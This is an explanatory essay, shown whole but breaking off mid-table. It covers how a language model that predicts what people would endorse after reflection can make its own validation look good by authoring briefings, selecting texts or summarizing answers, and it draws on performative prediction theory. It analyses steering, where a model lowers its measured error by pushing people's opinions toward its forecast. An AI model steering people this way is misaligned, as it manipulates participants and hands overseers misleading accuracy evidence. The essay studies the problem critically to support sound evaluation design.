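# Self-confirming validation when language models supply the information people reflect on

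## Predicting what people would endorse after reflection

Reflective endorsement is what a person accepts after becoming informed and thinking a question through, rather than their first reaction. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, because people often ask for things they would not want if they knew more. A system that could work out what they would endorse on reflection could act on that instead. Nobody can look this up, so researchers have started using language models to predict it.

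One way to test a prediction of what people would endorse after reflection is to let them reflect, ask what they now think, and compare their answers with the prediction. People need material to reflect on, such as background text, arguments, summaries or a chatbot's answers, and a language model can write this material. If the model being tested (or a similar one) wrote it, a match between the prediction and people's answers may result from the material's influence rather than the model's accuracy. Self-confirming validation is a test in which the model's influence on what people reflect on makes its prediction look more accurate than it is.

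### Decisions and volitions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what goal to give a very powerful AI, makes the best-known case for following reflective endorsement. In its example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred wanted the box with the diamond and would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would not help him, even though he asked for it.

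Yudkowsky's full proposal covers harder cases than a single missing fact. He proposes that the AI should act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Thinking faster would help someone who has planned an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks to reach a banana, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. The part about the people we wished we were covers desires that a person would disown. For example, Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at the decision once the hatred faded. "Coherent" means that the AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused one among 60%.

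Yudkowsky names three difficulties in predicting what people would want after reflection. A volition has *spread* when it is unpredictable, and *muddle* when it contradicts itself, as with someone who would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from results they would readily agree with once they heard the explanation to results they would find incomprehensible. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer instead of guessing.

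Distance matters most to anyone who wants to test a prediction. An experiment can show what people want after a weekend of reading and argument, but not what they would want as wiser and better versions of themselves. The weekend is a fairly short distance, and about as far as Yudkowsky thought people should extrapolate on each other's behalf. In his view, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, and should accept the friend's answer if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. But short distance is defined by what a person would readily agree with once it was explained, so somebody has to write the explanation.

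Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that disagreement is a misunderstanding hiding some objective that everyone's better self would endorse. They think societies contain deep conflicts that no argument will remove, and that people live together anyway because they have ways of settling them. This is a serious problem for the "coherent" part of Yudkowsky's proposal. It is less of a problem for the more modest project of predicting what informed people would think, since the prediction can be a 55 to 45 split.

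### How a language model makes the prediction

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that might have a complete readout of someone's brain state. A language model gets only a question and a description of a person or a population. Ma and Powell (2025) used a typical set-up in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* They had 376 American adults rate their agreement with 64 statements on a wide range of social topics. For each prediction, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short instruction to help predict a person's survey answers, three or eight statements with that person's real ratings, and a new statement with five levels of agreement to choose from. In a related test, the model saw one answer at a time, and its estimates of which attitudes go together tracked the human pattern well (a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match). But the estimates were too extreme. The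 real correlations between attitudes ran from −0.65 to 0.76, while the model's clustered near −1 and 1, which implied that people are much more consistent than they are.

To predict what a person would endorse after reflection, rather than what they think now, a researcher can ask a language model what that person would say after reading balanced material and discussing it with others. The model can answer directly, or it can simulate people who read, argue and vote. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a simpler version, a simulated citizens' assembly with no separate stage for information or discussion. The researchers draw citizen profiles from census data, have a language model vote as each citizen on a choice between two outcomes, and use the vote shares as training targets to change an AI's own preferences. An error in the predicted votes would then become an error in the preferences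 the AI is trained to have.

Language models can currently predict answers to ordinary survey questions fairly well in some cases. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built a simulated double of each of the 1,271 people who took a Baltimore survey in 2025, using their demographic details and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, then predicted the answers to 22 questions that were new in 2026. It ranked the questions by average answer with a rank correlation of 0.71, against about 0.2 for two simple statistical baselines, and its median error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some errors were large. For example, 64% of the simulated residents had opened a window in the past day, compared with 37.5% of real residents. The simulated residents also agreed with each other more than real residents did.

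Opinion after reflection is harder to predict. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a real deliberative poll, in which organizers survey a representative group before and after it learns about an issue and discusses it. The poll, held in South Korea in 2017, was about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six language models, they built 498 simulated participants from real respondents' records, gave them short summaries of both sides, and had them debate in groups of six. The figures below are the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

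| Stage | Real panel | Six models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

All six models' simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, although the real panel had recommended resuming it. When asked directly, without a character to play, all six models correctly stated the panel's recommendation. A model can therefore state the outcome of a deliberation correctly and still fail to simulate it. This also makes a famous old poll a poor test of direct prediction, because the model may have memorized the result. The simulation failure should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off and defined each simulated person by only five attributes (age, sex, province, occupation and party), while the real panel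 had a three-day session with experts and moderators.

Other recent evaluations are mostly discouraging too. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reported for the Pew Research Center that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on two large surveys and found that all of them greatly overstate how well a person's demographics predict their attitudes. Progress between models has been uneven so far. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, and the best model scored 0.81, about the same as a conventional statistical model (0.82) and below the 0.89 for the same people's real answers.

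Predictions about individuals look weaker still. The overview *synthetic respondents* lists a 2025 project in which Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" of particular people and compared the twins with those people on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.20.

### The ordinary test

With a record this mixed, nobody should act on a model's forecast of reflective endorsement without testing it. The obvious test has five steps.

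1. **Record the prediction.** The predictor, meaning the model whose forecast is under test, produces its forecast before any of the answers exist. Bafna and colleagues registered theirs on July 8, 2026, before the new survey began, along with the prompts, the statistical tests and the thresholds for success. The model could not have memorized the answers, and the researchers could not adjust the forecast afterwards.
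2. **Inform people.** The organizers recruit a validation sample, the people whose judgments they will compare with the prediction. They usually survey these people once at the start, and then give them a briefing, which can be any material to reflect on.
3. **Let them deliberate.** Participants discuss the question in small groups, put questions to experts, or think it over alone or with a chatbot.
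4. **Survey them.** The organizers ask the original question again. If they want reasons as well as votes, they also collect free-text answers, which someone then has to condense.
5. **Compare.** The researchers measure how far the prediction was from the final answers.

Steps 2 to 4 are roughly a deliberative poll. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, contrast this with ordinary polling, which collects unexamined opinions. A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue, and they stress that this public is hypothetical, since the actual public has not deliberated. The predictor is therefore forecasting opinions that exist only because the organizers set up a deliberation, and those opinions could depend on how they set it up.

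In the step 5 comparison, a predictor of reflective endorsement should at least beat the forecast that reflection changes nothing. In the Shin-Kori poll, a forecast copied from the first survey would have missed the final result by only 2.2 points, while the closest of the six simulations missed by 10. Totals can also stay stable while many participants change their views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzed three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting in the same direction. A model could therefore predict the overall percentage correctly and still be wrong about who holds which view.

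The *causal effect* of a briefing is the difference between what people conclude after reading it and what the same people would have concluded without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so researchers use a *control group*. They pick people at random to go without the briefing, or to get a different one, and use their responses to estimate the answers they can't observe. Jang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their simulated citizens. In debates on Korean policy questions, between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds. When the researchers reran the debates so that no agent could see what the others wrote, the groups ended up in nearly the same place in five of the six models, so most of the movement was not an effect of the agents reading one another's arguments.

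A predictor is *calibrated* if the outcomes to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking calibration takes many predictions, because a single deliberation that turns out as expected is compatible with almost any stated level of confidence.

### Four jobs for one model

A language model can play four roles in this test: predictor, briefing author, discussion partner, and summarizer. The briefing author writes the background text and the arguments for each side. The discussion partner answers participants' questions or argues with them. The summarizer condenses thousands of free-text answers into a few positions that the researchers can compare with the predictor's forecast. Until recently, people filled all four roles.

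The main reasons to hand these tasks to a language model are cost and scale. A survey is expensive even without deliberation. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for ten minutes with 1,000 people, according to a column on QOSHE, *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). Deliberation adds moderators, experts, balanced materials and days of participants' time. If a developer wants to check forecasts on 100 questions with 500 people for each, that takes 100 balanced briefings, 50,000 people's worth of discussion, and someone to read 50,000 written answers. A language model can draft the briefings in an afternoon, talk to each participant separately in their own language, and summarize the answers overnight.

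Different models could do these jobs. But once an organizer has paid for access to a good model, set it up and checked how it handles the topic, bringing in a different one takes extra time and money, and hiring human writers takes even more. Some of the jobs are already combined. Revel and Pénigaud describe recent systems for finding common ground in which language models write several candidate statements on behalf of a group and also predict how each member would rate them. The system then uses the predicted ratings to choose which statement to put forward.

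## How a validation study can confirm its own prediction

Suppose a city is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the center at busy times. A language model predicts that 70% of residents would support the charge after learning about it and thinking it over. The city recruits 500 residents as its validation sample, gives them a briefing that the same model wrote, and asks for their views. Of the 500, 67% support the charge, so the prediction appears to be only 3 points off. But if the residents had read an independent briefing, one produced without the predictor or models similar to it, only 55% would have supported the charge. By that standard the prediction was 15 points too high, and using the model's own briefing hid 12 points of the error.

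### The definition

A validation study is self-confirming if the predictor influenced the answers, or the way the researchers collected them, and this made the apparent error smaller than the true error. The *apparent error* is the gap between the prediction and what the study found. The *true error* is the gap between the prediction and what the same people would have answered after an independent briefing, with questions and summaries that the predictor had no part in. A study isn't self-confirming if a bad prediction matches the answers only by luck.

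Using the independent briefing as the benchmark is a choice. If the city only wanted to know how residents would respond to this particular briefing, 67% would be the correct answer and the model's true error would be 3 points. But a developer who wants an AI to act on what people would endorse on reflection needs to know what they would conclude without the AI's help. The benchmark is also not exact, since two careful teams of human writers might produce briefings that lead to 53% and 58% support without either figure being wrong.

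The closest existing account of the problem is *Mental AI* (2026), a preprint about systems that infer people's mental states. In one example, a system predicts that a user is anxious, then keeps describing ambiguous experiences as anxiety and asks follow-up questions in the same terms. Later, the user's own report fits the prediction better. The system may have been right all along, it may have made the user more anxious, or the user may have picked up its way of describing things. *Mental AI* calls this "post-deployment criterion endogeneity", meaning that the inference partly produces the evidence used to judge it. Reflective endorsement may be even more exposed to this problem, because many residents have no considered view of a congestion charge until they read the briefing, whereas the user was either anxious or not before the conversation started.

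### How the predictor's beliefs reach the answers

A model's beliefs, meaning loosely whatever it has learned that shapes its output, might include that congestion charges work and that drivers come to like them. These beliefs lead it to forecast high support. If it also writes the briefing, they shape the text, which then shapes people's answers. The forecast and the answers then have a common cause, so they can agree even if nobody sees the forecast. This kind of influence has four channels: exposure, authorship, selection and measurement.

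Exposure means that people see the prediction. A briefing might mention that most residents who study the charge end up supporting it, and some readers will take this as a reason to support it too. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes an experiment in which listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed it was popular with other users. A sealed forecast prevents exposure because the organizers record it before the study and hide it from participants and from whoever writes the briefing.

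Authorship is harder to deal with, because the author's views can shape a briefing without any intent to persuade. A model that predicts the charge will work might give three concrete examples in favor and one vague paragraph against. People do similar things without noticing. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment in which 12 psychology students each trained five rats to run a maze. All the rats were of the same strain, but the experimenter told half the students that theirs had been bred to be good at mazes. The supposedly bright rats did better from the start. Their trainers were friendlier and more enthusiastic, and said they had handled the rats more often and more gently.

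In selection, an organizer uses predictions to choose the text. The model might draft ten briefings, predict how readers would respond to each, and keep the one most likely to win their agreement. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that a prediction can fulfill itself only once someone relies on it for a further step. Choosing a briefing is such a step, so the prediction can fulfill itself even if participants never learn about it. The systems for finding common ground that Revel and Pénigaud describe already choose group statements this way.

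Measurement includes how the questions are worded and how the answers are summarized. Asking about "a charge to cut traffic" will probably get more support than asking about "a new fee on drivers". If a resident writes "fine, but fix the buses first", the summarizer has to decide whether that is a yes. These choices can move the result toward the forecast without anyone changing their mind. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who expects a student to do well. The teacher might set harder exercises, so that the student learns more, or might grade the exam generously.

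In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) found both kinds of effect in one experiment. Ten student experimenters each tested five people, who did a word puzzle and then walked down a hallway. Some of the puzzles contained words about old age. The researchers led half of the experimenters to expect these words to slow people down, and the other half to expect them to speed people up. The experimenters timed the walk with a stopwatch while infrared sensors recorded the actual time.

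| Experimenter expected | Timing method | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 seconds | 6.52 seconds |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 seconds | 6.73 seconds |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 seconds | 6.01 seconds |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 seconds | 6.43 seconds |

When the experimenters expected slower walking, people who had seen the old-age words actually walked more slowly. When the experimenters expected faster walking, the sensors showed almost no difference, but the stopwatch times showed faster walking. This happened even though the experimenters had a strict script to follow. With 50 participants, the effect sizes are uncertain, but the experiment shows why it matters who takes the measurements as well as who talks to the participants.

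### How drift hides an error

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a simple formula for an outcome that moves toward a prediction. Chan applies it to the probability of a single event, but it works equally well for the share of people who support something:

observed support = α × predicted support + (1 − α) × independently informed support

Here α is the drift, the fraction by which the predictor's influence narrows the gap between independently informed opinion and the prediction. In the congestion-charge example, predicted support is 70%, independently informed support is 55%, and α is 0.8, so observed support is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55, or 67%. The influence has closed 12 of the 15 points, leaving an apparent error of 3. In general, the apparent error is the true error multiplied by 1 − α.

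| Drift (α) | Observed support | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 15 points |
| 0.2 | 58% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 7.5 points |
| 0.8 | 67% | 3 points |
| 1 | 70% | 0 points |

With 500 participants, the margin of sampling error is about 4 points either way, so the city would report that the result was consistent with the prediction. A 15-point miss would be too large to attribute to chance. Drift can also reverse the ranking of two predictors. If a rival model predicts 60% and the city tests it with an independent briefing, the rival is 5 points off and looks worse than the first model, although its true error is only a third as large.

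The formula is a simplification because α is an average across people. Someone who drives into the center every morning may hardly respond to the briefing, while someone who has never thought about the subject may respond a lot. α also combines all four channels into one number, so it doesn't show whether people changed their minds or the summarizer misread their answers.

### Why a study with one group cannot detect the problem

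The city ran a study with one arm, so everyone got the model's briefing. The model predicted 70% support for the charge, and 67% of participants supported it. This result fits a drift of zero and independently informed support of 67%, which would make the model an excellent predictor. It also fits a drift of 0.5 with 64% support, 0.8 with 55%, or 0.9 with 40%. The study supplies one equation for two unknowns, drift and independently informed support, so it can't determine either. Recruiting more people would make the 67% more precise but would not show which combination is correct.

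Surveying people before the briefing doesn't help either. Suppose 45% of residents supported the charge at the start, and support then rose by 22 points, 10 from information that any good briefing would contain and 12 from the model's slant. With the first survey, researchers could measure the total rise but not how much came from each source.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a more general result about predictions that affect outcomes. One of its examples is a lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes default more likely. If the lender's model always makes the same prediction for people with the same characteristics, the data alone cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the characteristics. An explanation that ignores the prediction fits the data just as well.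 Varying the predictions at random solves the problem, and so do some assumptions about the mathematical form of the effects.

In a one-arm validation study, each topic comes with one forecast and one briefing, both from the same model. Repeating the study on 100 topics would therefore not separate accuracy from influence either, unless the researchers made similar assumptions. They need to give some randomly chosen people an independent briefing, which would also let them estimate α.

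Rosenthal and Jacobson faced the same difficulty in schools. When a teacher expects a child to do badly and the child does, the teacher may have caused the failure or just predicted it correctly. The researchers therefore picked about 20% of the children in one elementary school at random and told teachers that a test had identified these children as likely to make unusual intellectual gains. The chosen children's IQ scores rose more than their classmates' did. Because the children were chosen at random, the researchers could attribute the difference to the teachers' expectations.

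### How it differs from similar problems

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), by the sociologist who coined the term, describes a sound bank in 1932 that fails because a rumor of its insolvency sends depositors rushing to withdraw their money. Merton adds that the prophet will then cite the failure as evidence of having been right all along. A developer could cite the 67% in the same way. But the prediction about Merton's bank came true. The study only produces misleading evidence for the prediction that 70% of residents would support the charge after an independent briefing, which is still as wrong as it was before.

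Merton's depositors also had to hear the rumor and believe it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) makes this part of the definition by requiring that people react to a belief the prediction inspired in them. This excludes a sealed forecast combined with a slanted briefing, although that combination can mislead researchers just as badly. Biggs requires the predicted outcome to occur, which excludes cases where someone only mistakenly perceives it. A summarizer that counts doubtful answers as support could therefore make a validation study self-confirming without creating a self-fulfilling prophecy in Biggs's sense.

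Experimenter expectancy, which the rat and hallway experiments demonstrated, is a closer parallel. The usual protection is *blinding*, where the people who deal with participants don't know what result to expect. Blinding works less well when the same model makes the prediction and writes the briefing. An organizer can start a new session and leave the forecast out of the instructions, but the assumptions that produced the 70% forecast are still in the model.

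In self-confirming validation, the model influences the answers it is tested against. This is a different mistake from testing a model on its training data, for example by asking it about the Shin-Kori poll. Registering the forecast in advance, as Bafna and colleagues did, ensures that the model wasn't trained on the answers, but the model can still influence them.

The name resembles a term from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe situations in which each player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The players can still be wrong about what would follow from moves that nobody makes. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, describe an international agency that has two countries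 grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor invests everything in the other. The agency concludes that a country without monopolies gets no investment and a welfare of 0, compared with an average of 3.3 for a country with them. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest, and each country would have a welfare of 4. The agency keeps its false belief because the two countries never refuse at the same time.

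The agency's data are accurate but don't cover the case that matters, whereas in self-confirming validation the predictor changes the data. The two problems can occur together. A developer whose model keeps passing tests that use its own briefings has little reason to pay for an independent test, and so never sees the result that would reveal the error. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that players get out of such a situation only by experimenting enough with choices they would not normally make.

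### Hard cases

A predictor can be accurate and influential at the same time. If the model had predicted 55%, the formula would give observed support of 55% at any level of drift. The study would not be self-confirming, because there would be no error for the drift to mask. It would still be weak evidence, because at a drift of 0.8 a model with a 15-point error would have come within 3 points of the observed result. A correct result can also depend entirely on influence. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen discuss tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If a tool rates someone as high-risk, a court may imprison them, and prison itself may be the main cause of their later crimes. The rating would then be correct because of the imprisonment it led to, and researchers who only compared predictions with outcomes could not distinguish this from good judgment.

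Influence can also push people away from the forecast. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", and Harel quotes a classic example in which an economist predicts a wheat glut and falling prices, farmers respond by planting other crops, and the glut never arrives. In the congestion-charge study, residents might notice that the briefing is slanted and resent it. If support falls to 50%, the apparent error is 20 points and the prediction looks worse than it is, so the study is misleading but not self-confirming. If support instead overshoots the forecast and reaches 75%, the study is self-confirming, because the apparent error of 5 points is still smaller than the true error of 15. Some residents may also move toward the forecast while others move away, so a result near 55% doesn't prove that the briefing had no influence.

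The most difficult case is a briefing that only corrects a factual mistake. Suppose many residents believe the money from the charge would go into the city's general budget, but the law reserves it for buses. The model predicts that learning this will raise support to 70%, and its briefing mentions the law. Support then reaches 70%. If independent writers would also have mentioned the law, with the same effect, then independently informed support is 70% too, and the model predicted it correctly even though its own briefing changed people's minds.

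If independent writers would have left the law out, and support would then have been 55%, the study is self-confirming even though every sentence in the model's briefing is true. That label seems harsh when the model's briefing included a relevant fact that the human writers would have missed. The organizers could show the writers the model's list of facts, but then the model would influence the independent briefing too. The objection is to giving the model full credit for predicting a result it helped bring about. It isn't a criticism of the residents, who may well have reached a better judgment because they knew about the buses.

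## Forecasts that change their own outcomes in machine learning

Economists argued about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before language models existed. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because a forecast with enough authority changes what people do, which changes the result. In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes is escaping from his enemy Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all. This reasoning never ends, because any prediction that both men know about gives one of them a reason to change his plan.

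### Public forecasts that come true

Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied elections, where a forecast may lead voters to support the predicted winner or the predicted loser. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change events, from private ones, which have no effect because nobody else hears them. All three concluded that a public prediction can change events and still come true, as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps.

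Let y be the forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and let R(y) be the outcome once the forecast is public. The forecast comes true if R(y) = y. The difference R(y) − y can't be negative at y = 0, because no outcome is below 0, or positive at y = 1, because no outcome is above 1. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some y, and that forecast comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate this in *Performative Prediction* by pointing out that nobody can draw an unbroken pencil line from the left side of a square to the right side without touching the diagonal.

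In the congestion-charge example, the drift formula gives R(y) = 0.8y + 0.11, which equals y only at 0.55. The only forecast that comes true exactly is 55%, the independently informed level of support. With a different R, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose residents follow the crowd, so that support is 40% after any forecast up to 45%, 70% after any forecast of 65% or more, and rises steadily in between. Then forecasts of 40%, 55% and 70% all come true. If support would have been 55% without a forecast, a forecast of 70% is 15 points too high but still matches the outcome exactly.

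*Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes a bandwagon effect in which people sometimes move toward the most popular policy position as well as the leading candidate. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models a society of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because people then do what the forecaster predicts.

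The 1954 argument also proves only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera points out that to find it, a forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn this. Using a model of an economy under uncertainty, *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Even in the simple case, a jump in R can leave no correct forecast. Suppose support follows the drift formula again, but the city stops advertising the charge whenever the forecast reaches 55%, which lowers support by 5 points. Every forecast below 55% then turns out too low, and every forecast of 55% or more turns out too high.

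### Models that change their own data

A navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down the fastest road can make that road slow. Standard machine learning theory leaves out this effect because it assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data it will face. Machine learning researchers mostly ignored the problem until 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework of performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the navigation example throughout its survey of the field.

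The framework represents a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results when people use model θ. In the standard theory, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Distance between distributions is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the data points would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the model is a single forecast of support and ε is 0.8, raising the forecast by 10 points can raise actual support by at most 8 points.

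*Performative risk* is a model's average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model both makes the predictions and affects the data they are tested on, so it can be good in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error of any model on the data it brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is tested on the data that it brings about itself.

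A developer can check stability by collecting data while the model is in use, retraining on them, and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to check because it depends on how people would respond to every alternative model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. A better model may exist, but the developer will find no reason in the data to look for it.

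### What retraining can fix

Developers usually handle changing data by retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data change. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a counterpart to the 1954 result, with the advantage that it gives a procedure for finding the stable model.

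Suppose the city's model is one number, its forecast of support, and the error is the squared difference between the forecast and each resident's answer, counting support as 1 and opposition as 0. Then γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With a drift of 0.8, ε is 0.8, so the theorem applies. The city repeats its study with new residents each time and uses each result as the next forecast.

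| Round | Forecast | Observed support | Apparent error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 67% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 2 | 67% | 64.6% | 2.4 points | 12 points |
| 3 | 64.6% | 62.7% | 1.9 points | 9.6 points |
| 4 | 62.7% | 61.1% | 1.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 10 | 57.0% | 56.6% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

The true error shrinks by a fifth in each round, so repeated studies would eventually lead the city to 55%. But most organizers would stop after the first result, because it is already within the margin of sampling error.

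Convergence to 55% also assumes, as the basic framework does, that people respond to each model as if it were the first one they had encountered. If the city instead went back to the same residents, and they had kept the views they formed in round 1, the new forecast and the residents' starting point would both be 67%. The result would be 67% again, and retraining would stop 12 points from the right answer.

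Retraining can also lead to the wrong result if people respond too strongly to the forecast. In the crowd-following example, support rises by 1.5 points for each extra point of forecast in the middle range, so ε is 1.5 and the theorem doesn't apply. If the first forecast is 56%, support is 56.5%, then 57.25% after retraining, and it eventually settles at 70%. If the first forecast is 54%, support ends up at 40%. Both end points are stable, and the forecast matches the data perfectly at each.

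### Learning and steering

A model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate with a simple identity. Let φ be the model currently in use and θ a possible replacement:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the replacement's error on the current data, and reducing it is *learning*. The term in brackets is the change in error from changing the data, and making it negative is *steering*. For example, a video site can reduce its error by learning what its users like or by getting them to like what it already recommends.

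When the outcome is endorsement, learning means finding out what people would conclude from an independent briefing, and steering means moving them toward conclusions the model can predict more easily. The congestion-charge example shows how the two can trade off. Here φ is the forecast of 55%, which leaves support at its independently informed level. With the same squared error as before and a drift of 0.8, three possible forecasts score as follows.

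| Forecast | Observed support | Error on independent opinion (learning) | Change from steering | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 70% | 67% | 0.270 | −0.048 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 91% | 0.450 | −0.360 | 0.090 |

The correct forecast, 55%, has the worst score. Each resident's answer is 0 or 1, so 55% can't be close to any of them, and residents who are split are harder to predict than residents who nearly all agree. The performatively optimal forecast is 100%, even though it is 45 points away from what residents would have concluded independently. Real residents would probably not follow a forecast that far, but the 70% forecast also scores better than the correct one, and a shift of 12 points is more plausible.

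The result depends on how the developer scores the forecast. If the developer compares it only with overall support, a forecast of 55% has no error and scores best. But machine learning developers commonly score the forecast against each person's answer separately, which favors a model that creates agreement.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods for minimizing performative risk directly. Minimizing that risk makes sense for a lender that cares about its losses however they arise. It would be a mistake in a test of reflective endorsement, because training would reward the model for changing the opinions it is supposed to discover.

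Steering is sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those students, and hope the predictions turn out wrong. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe two attitudes to such effects: one treats influence as potentially good, and the other tries to counteract it. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's view that neither is satisfactory, since the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits. An organizer who hands out a briefing also wants to change people's minds, at least where they are misinformed. But steering is a problem in a validation study because it raises the predictor's score without giving it better information about people.

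### Calibrated predictions that explain nothing

A developer cannot catch a steering model by checking its calibration. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect outcomes, and shows that these predictions can be useless.

The proof covers a demanding form of calibration called *multicalibration*. Let x be the predictor's information about a person, p its forecast and y the outcome. For every test c in some collection, the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) must be close to zero. If c is 1 for everyone, this only requires the average forecast to match the average outcome, as in the 1954 papers. If c is 1 for people who drive to work and 0 for everyone else, the average forecast must also match the average outcome among those drivers. Other tests apply the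 same requirement to people who received particular forecasts.

Perdomo reaches this result through a game that seems harder. In each round, an algorithm commits to a forecast, and an opponent who has seen the forecast chooses the outcome. Existing algorithms keep the average errors in this game close to zero whatever the opponent does. One uses its past errors in similar cases to pick the forecast at which the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. People reacting to a forecast can't cause larger errors than an opponent trying to defeat it could. So the forecaster can run the algorithm on real people for n rounds, keep the forecasting rule from each round, and choose one of these rules at random for each new person.

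The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as in ordinary statistics. Unlike the 1954 argument, this one doesn't need a continuous response, so it works even when a school gives extra help to every student below a cutoff. However, the sample may need to be large. With 100 tests, the paper's bound guarantees errors below 0.05 with 95% confidence only after about 177,000 rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and a real study might need far fewer.

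This answers Morgenstern, but calibration is a weak achievement. In Perdomo's example, the predictor has no information about individuals and the outcome is yes or no. The true probability of a yes is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher.

| Forecast | True probability of yes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
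| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
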